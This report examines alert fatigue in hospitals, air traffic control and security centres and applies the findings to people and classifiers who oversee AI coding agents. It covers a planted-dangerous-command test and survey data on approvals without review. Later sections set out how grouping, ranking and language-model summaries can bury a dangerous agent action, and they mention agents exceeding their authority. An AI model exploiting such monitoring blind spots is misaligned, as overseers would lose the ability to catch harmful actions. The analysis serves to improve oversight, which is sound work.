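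The first explanation was overload. If it was right, clinicians with more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. There were over a million alerts, too many to judge by hand, so the researchers counted an alert as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were such repeats.

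Clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders at about the same rate as those who saw fewer. But the likelihood of accepting any given reminder was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

A 30% drop in acceptance is large enough to cancel the benefit of the extra reminder. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop, which a comparison between clinicians cannot prove, because clinicians who get more reminders also tend to have more complicated patients.

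The second explanation was that repeated exposure desensitises clinicians. If so, they should accept a new reminder most often when it first appears, and less often as the months pass. Only six new reminders, covering 46 clinicians, had enough data to test this. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of the six reminders, which was for flu vaccination, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

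The data therefore supported part of the overload explanation but not desensitisation. But six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. These clinicians were already getting more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become desensitised to reminders in general before the six new ones arrived.

The result for repeats is also ambiguous. Ancker and colleagues interpret it as overload, but clinicians could equally have learnt that repeats are rarely useful, which is discounting. Clinicians may also dismiss a repeat without being tired or distrustful, because they have already decided that the patient can safely take the two drugs together. When they had overridden the first instance of a drug alert, they overrode later instances for the same patient 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the first.

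Other studies disagree with these results in both directions. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' responses to clinical-trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. They also cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. A study of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin is more relevant to safety because expert reviewers judged which overrides were mistakes. The only factor associated with mistaken overrides was the number of non-critical alerts shown at the same time.

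Timing can also matter. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's record with a specific goal and getting an alert about something else, which was not a priority at that moment. Another participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them. Low fatigue scores in a staff survey therefore do not show that alerts are working.

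### Why air traffic controllers may be different

Radar software warns air traffic controllers when it predicts that two aircraft will come closer together than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. They looked for a "cry-wolf" effect, in which false alerts erode trust. Such an effect should make controllers at the facilities with more false alerts respond to true alerts later or less often.

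Among air traffic controllers, a higher false-alert rate was not associated with more missed responses, longer delays or more cases of aircraft getting too close. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

This is evidence against the idea that false alerts always make people stop responding, but it is limited. A comparison of five facilities has little power to detect a moderate effect, and only about 263 of the alerts were true, or some 50 per facility. Some controllers also act before an alert, which makes it hard to measure their response to the alert itself.

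The difference from hospitals is most likely due to precision, the share of alerts that are real. Of the controllers' alerts, 53% were true. In the first nurse study, only about one in eight clinical alarms in the intensive-care unit and one in a hundred on the ward were actionable. People in experiments by Getty and colleagues mostly responded quickly as long as at least 39% of alerts were real, so the laboratory evidence predicts little or no cry-wolf effect at the controllers' level of precision.

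Controllers are also already watching the aircraft. The alert uses the same radar picture that they use to direct traffic, so, unlike a nurse in the corridor who cannot see the patient, they can check it at a glance and don't depend on it to notice a conflict. Controllers may also find false alerts easier to tolerate, since the aircraft may really have been converging, whereas a patient brushing their teeth can set off a false heart alarm.

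Alerts in air traffic control are not generally reliable. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the figures can't be used to test whether controllers ignore true alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports a far worse case from West Africa, where experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. Wickens and colleagues studied no facility where nearly all alerts were false, so their finding shouldn't be extended to one.

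Some simulator results support the opposite conclusion. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots tracked a target while a cockpit display warned them about nearby traffic. As false alerts increased, the students complied less with the warnings and tracked the target better, presumably because they spent less effort on the warnings. Trained controllers may behave differently from students, but the two studies also differ in task and equipment, so training may not explain the different results.

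### What security analysts mean by a false positive

Security operations centres are teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in them and interviewed 21. The participants confirmed that most of the alerts they see are false alarms, and that somebody has to check them by hand.

Many of these alarms, however, were what the paper calls benign triggers: the tool correctly detected the behaviour it was looking for, but that behaviour was legitimate in the organisation. For example, a rule that detects network scanning will also fire when the company's own administrators scan the network. In the terms used for agents, most of these "false positives" are non-actionable alerts rather than false alarms. The 99% in the title is an analyst's impression, not a measured error rate.

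A more accurate detector of network scans would still flag the administrators. To avoid flagging them, the tool would need information about who they are and what they are supposed to be doing. The analysts therefore wanted alarms to include the reason they were triggered and some context.

*Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres*, a 2025 review by Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys*, covers ways to automate the sorting of alerts and to share the work between analysts and AI. These approaches may shorten the queue of alerts. Evidence on whether false alerts cause analysts to miss attacks is weaker in security research than in medicine, because interviews record what analysts think of their alerts, not how often they overlook a real one.

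### Sorting drug alerts by severity

Severity tiers make serious alerts look or behave differently from minor ones. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction checking service. One tiered its alerts by severity and the other showed them all alike. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports that prescribers accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the one without.

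That is the largest effect of any change to the form of alerts in this literature, but it probably overstates how much tiers improve attention. People almost never do anything 100% of the time. Some systems don't allow prescribers to override the most severe warnings, and if this one didn't, the figure reflects that restriction rather than prescribers' attention. The comparison was also between two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways.

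A later evaluation shows that prescribers override even top-tier alerts when few of them call for a change. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that software at a large teaching hospital generated 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021, and that prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. A single combination of blood thinners accounted for about half of the alerts. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those, so the prescribers were usually right to dismiss the warning.

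The tiers are hard to define well. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports no clear consensus on how many levels there should be or what to call them. The experts consulted for it wanted severity to reflect the risks and benefits for the patient, but the companies that supply the interaction lists don't know the patient and have to rate a generic case. One expert said an interaction should count as more severe when a safer drug is readily available, because there is less reason to accept the risk.

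### Fewer alarms and better outcomes

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarms in several ways, including delaying them briefly, widening the limits that trigger them and replacing electrodes. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) systematically reviewed which changes reduce the frequency of alarms. They found some promising changes but no proven ones, partly because most studies had changed several things at once. Even a proven reduction in alarms would not necessarily leave patients better off.

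Measuring the benefit to patients would take a much larger study. In the San Francisco units, 17 of 461 patients (3.7%) had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month. If an alarm programme cut arrests by a fifth, a conventional trial would need about 9,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Together, the two groups would equal 40 months of admissions to all five units. Randomising whole units instead of patients would require even more patients. Researchers understandably count alarms instead, but this leaves the safety of removing alarms mostly untested.

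*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they had a manual on alarm management and 46.9% afterwards. A response was effective if the nurse checked the alarm and either dealt with its cause or told a doctor. This is a better measure than response speed.

Override rates can fall without any improvement in attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which its pharmacists overrode 86% of alerts instead of 93%. Removing those alerts could explain the drop by itself. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without responding differently to any of them. To show that attention had improved, the hospital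 would have to compare responses to the same kind of alert before and after the change.

All such trials have a more basic problem. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. A hospital that halves its alarms therefore has no good way to predict how much more attention staff will give the rest.

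### What should carry over to AI agents

The findings about alerts should transfer best to monitoring AI agents, since they depend least on who is monitoring. A single badly configured agent or rule could flood a queue, as one patient with a weak heart signal did, so it makes sense to look for the largest sources of alerts before making changes that affect everyone. Many alerts should also come from legitimate actions that match a dangerous pattern, as they do for security analysts.

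The prescribing results are probably the best guide to how developers treat permission prompts, because in both cases a busy person reads text on a screen and can dismiss it with a click. I expect developers to accept or reject prompts less carefully when several arrive together, and to repeat their earlier answer when the same request comes back. Repeating an answer is riskier with agents because the same shell command can do something different in another folder, whereas a patient's drug combination may be unchanged since the last warning.

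Severity tiers should help too, as long as the top tier stays small and mostly correct. If one harmless pattern triggers half of an operator's "critical" alerts, the operator will learn to dismiss that tier, as the prescribers did.

Response times from hospital wards are a poor guide to alert fatigue in people who monitor AI agents. They include the time staff spend walking to the room and caring for other patients, and they depend on whether anyone can hear the alarm. An agent's permission prompt stops the work until somebody answers, so a fatigued developer has a reason to answer quickly. The danger is that the developer approves the request without reading it, which would count as good performance in a study of response times.

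The reassuring results from nurses and controllers depend heavily on professional practice. Nurses responded quickly to actionable alarms, apparently because they knew their patients, and controllers often acted before the alert because they were already watching the traffic. A developer who starts five agents and turns to other work has neither advantage. About half of the controllers' alerts were also true, compared with an estimated 4% for both stages of Anthropic's classifier. An operator would be in a similar position only if the monitor were far more precise and the operator followed the agent's work closely enough to judge an alert at a glance.

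## Evidence from people who approve the actions of AI agents

The most direct evidence is a test Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor inserted one dangerous command into each of 1,053 paid testers' permission prompts, and the testers approved most of these commands. Anthropic sells the agent in question and published the result to support replacing most permission prompts with an automatic classifier, which is a reason to check how the test was run.

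### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March, it had reported 93%. The company takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because most actions are harmless and users are right to approve them.

Suppose again that 2 of 10,000 actions are harmful. An operator who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake approves 99.98% of the actions, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. An operator who approves 97% rejects 300 actions, and the approval rate is the same whether those 300 include both harmful actions or neither. If the operator chose the 300 at random, they would include 0.06 harmful actions on average.

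The rise from 93% to 97% is also weak evidence of fading attention, because the agent may have made fewer mistakes by August or the two figures may cover different users.

The approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The people most tired of prompts may therefore contribute few prompts to the average. These settings are better evidence that people find prompts a burden than the approval rate is, but they don't show whether anyone overlooked a harmful action.

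Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they clearly don't accept everything it proposes. But rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a different one, and plans may be wrong more often than single commands.

### The planted-command test

To measure attention, researchers need to know which prompts should be rejected. In Anthropic's test, the researchers knew this because they had planted the dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

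Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The vendor counted the command as caught if the tester did not approve it, whatever the reason. A tester who noticed the danger but approved the command anyway, because nothing in the environment was worth protecting, counted as having missed it.

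The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, and the remaining cells of this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester caught | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

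With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The classifier and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, a gain of about half a percentage point. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. A person who reviewed only the commands that the classifier allows would therefore add less than the overall rate of 13.6% suggests.

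Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for this test, which is a serious gap because a reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100%. Excessive blocking probably doesn't explain the classifier's lead, because an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March evaluation. But the testers' result is harder to interpret without false-alarm rates. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands, close to the 3% or so of all permission prompts that people reject in ordinary use, so they may hardly have been telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

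### How much exposure explains

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen at least 50 prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise and that the testers had become desensitised.

However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who read little and approved quickly, so some of the drop could come from differences between the groups rather than from the effect of seeing 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the planted command or how many testers were in each group.

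Even if the whole drop is real, exposure during the session explains only a small part of the failure. The early testers already missed 83% of the commands, and the late testers missed 95%. With the early testers as the baseline, the extra prompts account for about one in eight of the late testers' misses. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as the early ones, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, so shorter sessions and more breaks would leave most of the problem in place.

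People who test software for a living may have approved thousands of similar prompts at work, so they may already have been desensitised when the session began. The test can't measure the effect of that earlier exposure, so it limits only how much desensitisation a single session can cause.

Another likely cause is that Anthropic's testers didn't know what to look for, as they were unaware that the study was about dangerous commands. The students in Vance and colleagues' app experiment had learnt which permissions were dangerous, and at first they rejected 87% of dangerous apps. Rarity alone doesn't seem to be enough of an explanation, since Wolfe's volunteers, who knew that they were searching for tools, still found 70% of the rare ones. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the people in both experiments had a definite target and did much better than Anthropic's testers.

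### Prompts that are hard to judge

A permission prompt usually shows a command but not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave them too little information. Some reports fall into both groups. For example, a prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Even an alert operator would have to open the script to find out what that code does.

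The paper concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. That is plausible, but a collection of problem reports can't show how often people approve such prompts without harm.

People can also make an effort to check an agent's work and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work could contain silent defects, meaning errors that cause no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed such a defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they detected varied substantially, so an operator's confidence is a poor guide to whether a check worked. Alert fatigue is a poor explanation for these misses because the participants were actively checking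 the agents' work.

Passi and Singh saw something similar during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speeds and then average across flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps from the data to the result.

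A permission prompt would probably not have helped these scientists, because it would have been a request to run an analysis script, which they wanted the agent to do. They were experts who examined runs afterwards, with no stream of prompts to answer. The error was hard to see for reasons unrelated to fatigue. The fieldwork can't show how common such errors are, and Passi and Singh did not measure anyone's attention.

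They also describe a check that does work at a glance. The project's lead researcher plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot can look fine even when every label is off by one video frame, an error that can arise when an agent moves data between a programming language that starts counting at 0 and another that starts at 1.

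Passi and Singh argue more generally that people can't intervene usefully unless they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have some control over it. They think companies tend to offer pause buttons and approval prompts because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. The planted-command test fits this argument, since the testers could stop the command but rarely did.

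### Whether low stakes explain the misses

Anthropic's testers had little reason to protect the environment they were working in, so approving commands without reading them may have been sensible. Real users can lose their own work, so they may catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approve seven kinds of action without close review. About a third of the developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These developers reported approving without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven kinds, which suggests that low stakes are not the main cause.

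Awareness of the risks was not associated with closer review, either. Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because developers who approve freely may run into more incidents and learn about them that way.

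Sixty-four percent of respondents often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was lower for each individual kind, ranging from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and other outside services.

General carelessness doesn't seem to explain the failure. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, were more careful about four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

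The survey is independent of Anthropic, but it relies on self-reports. Some respondents may call a two-second glance a close review, and others may approve freely because they have confined the agent to where it can do little damage. The sample isn't representative. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific, and excluded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because they were completed too quickly.

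### What the comparison with a classifier leaves out

Anthropic concludes that its classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. "Manual review" here means typical users clicking through prompts. In March, Anthropic had written that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The statements are compatible because the testers were evidently not reviewing carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but the test provides no evidence of how well people do this when they make an effort.

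The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes the testers' result more alarming but may overstate the classifier's accuracy. When the classifier missed real dangerous actions in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it was usually harder to judge whether the user had agreed to the action than whether it was dangerous. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

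Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. For sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, it had a model grade how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode is safer. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 10 in each were seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Users also chose their own mode, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The planted-command test is better evidence because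 the testers and the classifier were given the same commands.

### What users watch for

Some users respond to prompt fatigue by changing how they supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study in which Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

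Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session. The experienced group would then be mostly users who were comfortable with autonomy from the start.

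More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The Decoder lists five reasons, and none is that an action looked dangerous. Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

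*SWE-chat* (2026) examined real coding sessions. In its Claude Code sessions, people interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of the agent's turns, but they pushed back on its response after about 46% of their instructions. Together with the 97% approval rate, this suggests that users pay much more attention to whether the agent is doing the task well than to whether a particular command is safe.

Interrupting an agent is a reasonable way to get good code, since a developer can ask for another attempt, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes a database in a second. It also requires somebody to be watching. Half of Claude Code's work steps last under about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% took more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch all of a run that long.

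### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that supervising agents gradually destroys the abilities that supervision requires. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in 1983, called the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice, which leaves them badly prepared for the rare cases that the machine can't handle.

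Applied to agents, the argument is that a developer who delegates coding writes less code and loses touch with how the program works. Reviewing the agent's work would then take more effort, so the developer would fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Newcomers may never acquire the skills at all. This problem would differ from desensitisation because fewer prompts might restore an operator's attention, but not a skill that the operator has lost or never had.

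Most of the evidence for the decline comes from other kinds of automation and AI, including an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. The evidence from people who use agents comes mainly from a study of developers by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu and a workshop paper by Catalan and colleagues on how closely engineers engage with coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and became distant from the code they had to review.

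These findings show that people take shortcuts when they oversee agents, but not that the same people used to be better at it. To establish that, researchers would have to test people's unaided skills before they start supervising agents and again months later, and compare them with a similar group that doesn't use agents. The position paper, the study of developers and the fieldwork report also share an author, Samir Passi.

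Wu and colleagues provide separate evidence that supervision is tiring. In their survey, 63% of respondents rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, even though 83% said agents had reduced their workload. But a one-time survey can't show whether anyone's abilities have declined.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learnt which search results to trust. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while its plan is still unfolding. This is a good reason to think that overseeing agents is harder than judging search results, but not that people get worse at it with practice. The higher interruption rate among experienced users is weak evidence against such a decline.

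Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training, which they present as a risk, not an observed effect. If companies treat user approval as a sign of success, and tired operators approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could produce agents whose work is harder to scrutinise. The planted-command test suggests that approvals would be a poor training signal for safety, because the testers approved about six in seven of the commands they should have rejected.

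## Grouping alerts, and how a critical event gets lost in a group

The testers in Anthropic's study judged one prompt at a time. An operator who watches many agents through a monitor often sees alerts in groups. Grouping makes a long queue look manageable, but a dangerous action can end up among dozens of routine ones.

Suppose a monitor raises 1,200 alerts in a day, and the interface shows them as 40 groups of 30. One group contains a critical alert about a command that deletes a team's shared branches, along with 29 alerts about routine repository commands. An operator who opens this group and reads three alerts at random has a 10% chance of reading the critical one. If the operator then caught dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of stopping the deletion would be about 1.4%.

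Grouping alone doesn't improve these odds. An operator who reads three alerts from every group reads 120 of the 1,200, or 10%, the same as reading 120 at random from an ungrouped list. Grouping helps only if similar alerts are quicker to read together, or if the groups help the operator find the critical alerts.

### Duplicates and shared fields

The simplest method is to remove duplicates. If a new alert matches an earlier one in every field except the time, the software adds one to a counter instead of showing a new item. When an agent tries a blocked command 20 times, the operator sees one alert with a count of 20. The count is useful because an agent that keeps retrying needs more attention than one that stopped after the first refusal.

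This is safe only if a repeat contains nothing new. Elastic's *Microsoft Defender XDR Incident External Alerts* describes a rule that imports incidents from Microsoft's security software, Defender. Defender sends an update whenever an incident changes, including when the alerts in it change. The rule suppresses these updates so that each incident has only one alert in Elastic. An operator who has already dealt with that alert gets no new one if the incident grows.

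A second method groups alerts that arrive close together and have the same values in certain fields, called the group key. Alertmanager, part of the open-source monitoring system Prometheus, works this way and lets a company choose the fields. For AI agents, the key might be the project and the tool, so that alerts about repository commands in one project form a group.

Prometheus' *Configuration* lists three timers. By default, Alertmanager waits 30 seconds after a group's first alert to collect others before it notifies anyone. If more alerts join later, it waits five minutes before sending another notification. If nothing changes, it sends a reminder after four hours.

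These delays matter more for agents than for servers. Suppose the first routine repository alert arrives at 10:00:00 and the operator gets a notification at 10:00:30. If the agent deletes the branches at 10:01, the operator won't be notified until about 10:05:30. The company can shorten the timers, but it will then send more notifications.

Some products can group alerts by time alone. PagerDuty's *Time-Based Alert Grouping* describes a feature in which the first alert on a service opens an incident, and later alerts on that service join it for a set period. Unrelated alerts can therefore share a group just because they arrived within the same period. PagerDuty's *Global Alert Grouping* describes a stricter option that requires an exact match on chosen fields.

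### Clustering by similarity

Exact matching fails when related alerts differ slightly, for example because two monitors have different names for the same action. Valdes and Skinner, in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation* (2001), proposed a method for software that detects network attacks. It compares each new alert with the existing groups, feature by feature. Each comparison gives a similarity *s* between 0 and 1. Each feature also has a weight *E*, which expresses how strongly it should match if the alerts are related. The overall similarity is the weighted average:

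similarity = (*E*₁*s*₁ + *E*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + …)

The new alert joins the most similar group if the similarity is above a threshold. Otherwise it starts a new group. The weights depend on the situation. For instance, the sender's address gets a low weight in attacks where the sender forges it.

Applied to the branch deletion, with made-up values, the comparison with the group of routine repository commands might look like this:

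| Feature | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Repository | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Time | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Kind of action | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The weighted average is 2.58 / 3.0 = 0.86. This is above a threshold of 0.7, so the deletion joins the routine commands even though the feature that makes it dangerous hardly matches. To prevent this, Valdes and Skinner let the company set a minimum similarity for any feature. If the minimum for the kind of action is 0.5, the deletion can't join this group, however well the other features match.

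Valdes and Skinner's software reduced 4,439 alerts from three weeks of live traffic to 604 groups, an 86% reduction. Their paper's summary gives a smaller reduction for live use, of one-half to two-thirds. In a simulated attack lasting about 15 minutes, the detectors raised more than 1,000 alerts, most of them about permitted file transfers. Combining each detector's alerts that had similar sources and targets reduced the total to about 60. Valdes and Skinner did not test whether operators found attacks more often or sooner.

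Other software learns which alerts belong together from what operators do. PagerDuty's *Intelligent Alert Grouping* describes an algorithm that learns partly from the alerts people merge by hand. If tired operators merge unrelated alerts to clear the queue, the software might learn to form groups that are too broad.

### Groups with a common cause

*Using Root Cause Analysis to Handle Intrusion Detection Alarms* (Julisch, 2003) uses clustering to find out why alarms keep occurring. In one example, faulty network software on a web server breaks its traffic into fragments. Fragmented traffic can be a sign of an attack, so the server can set off an alarm every time it answers a visitor.

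Julisch's method replaces exact values with broader ones until a single description covers many alarms. For example, it replaces a visitor's address with "web clients" and a date with "workdays". From the resulting description, an expert can see that one server triggers this alarm on workdays when it answers web clients, and can then look for the cause and fix it. At one site, employees' visits to Amazon set off alarms because Amazon's web addresses contained text that the detector associated with an attack on network equipment.

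Julisch tested the method on 192 monthly logs from 16 detectors. On average, 18 descriptions covered about 90% of the alarms in a log, and experts needed one to two hours to interpret them. For four of the detectors, he then wrote rules to filter out the alarms he had explained, and these rules removed an average of 70% of the next month's alarms.

The reduction varied greatly between detectors. It averaged about 95% for one at a web-hosting company, where the alarms were very repetitive. For another, outside a large company's firewall, it was close to zero in two of the months, because a temporary network fault had produced over a million alarms in one month and then disappeared. Most of that detector's alarms were about real attacks, which rarely continued from one month to the next. The size of the reduction depends partly on how repetitive the alarms are, so a company can't assume its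 own agents' alerts will shrink by 70%.

The method also assumes that similar alarms have the same cause. Julisch acknowledged that it is generally impossible to be certain what triggered a particular alarm. A real attack can match the description of a harmless fault. He did not measure how many true alarms his filters would discard, and argued that the number would depend on the skill of the person writing the rules, how much the network changed and what attackers knew about the filters.

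For agents, this approach is probably most useful for finding the source of repeated alerts. If a nightly clean-up job causes 200 deletion alerts, the company can give the job its own account with narrow permissions or change how the job works, so nobody has to keep dismissing the alerts.

### Causal sequences and written summaries

Alerts can also belong together because one action made the next possible, even if the alerts have little in common. Correlation joins such alerts into a sequence. To do this, Valdes and Skinner drop the requirement that alerts report the same kind of attack. Their software checks whether one step could plausibly follow another, such as a break-in after a scan of the same machine. If an attacker appears to have taken over a machine, the software also adds that machine to the list of places the attacker may be operating from.

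In the simulated attack, an intruder scanned two machines, stole a password file, broke into the mail server and used it to reach a more important machine. The software combined these steps into one report. This shows that the method can reconstruct an attack, but one scenario staged by the developers isn't enough to tell how often it would succeed.

A shared file or access token might link alerts from different AI agents. For example, one agent exports customer records to a file, a second compresses the file, and a third uploads it. Grouping by agent will keep the three alerts separate, but software can join them if it records which agents created and used the file.

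A language model can also summarise a group of alerts in a few sentences. In Microsoft's security software, for example, an AI assistant summarises the activity in an incident and suggests steps for fixing it. The operator may read the summary instead of the alerts.

For the example group, a summary might read "The agent tidied up old branches and updated the repository." That may be accurate, but it leaves out that the agent deleted branches the whole team uses. The risk is greater if the alerts contain text that an agent wrote, because the summary may repeat the agent's mistaken claim that the user had agreed to the action.

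### How ranking changes the odds

The 10% chance applies only if the operator opens the right group. An operator who has time for 10 of the 40 groups and picks them at random has a 25% chance of opening it, so the chance of reading the critical alert falls to 2.5%. A good ranking can put the group near the top, but its position depends on what the software uses to rank it.

Suppose the monitor gives each alert a risk score between 0 and 1, and the 29 routine alerts in the group each score 0.35. Of the other 39 groups, 20 contain only alerts that score 0.40, and 19 contain only alerts that score 0.30. The table shows where the deletion's group ranks if the monitor correctly gives the deletion a high score of 0.95, and where it ranks if the monitor wrongly gives it 0.30.

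| Ranking method | Deletion scores 0.95 | Deletion scores 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe member | 1st of 40 | 21st of 40 |
| Average of all members | 21st of 40 | 21st of 40 |
| Usual score of the commonest type | 21st of 40 | 21st of 40 |

The deletion's score of 0.95, among 29 scores of 0.35, raises the group's average only to 0.37. Ranking by the most common alert type doesn't count the deletion at all. The group gets into the ten that the operator opens only if groups are ranked by their most severe member and the monitor gave the deletion a high score.

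A monitor can misjudge whether the user agreed to an action, as Anthropic's classifier did, and so give a dangerous action a low score. Any ranking based on that score will repeat the error.

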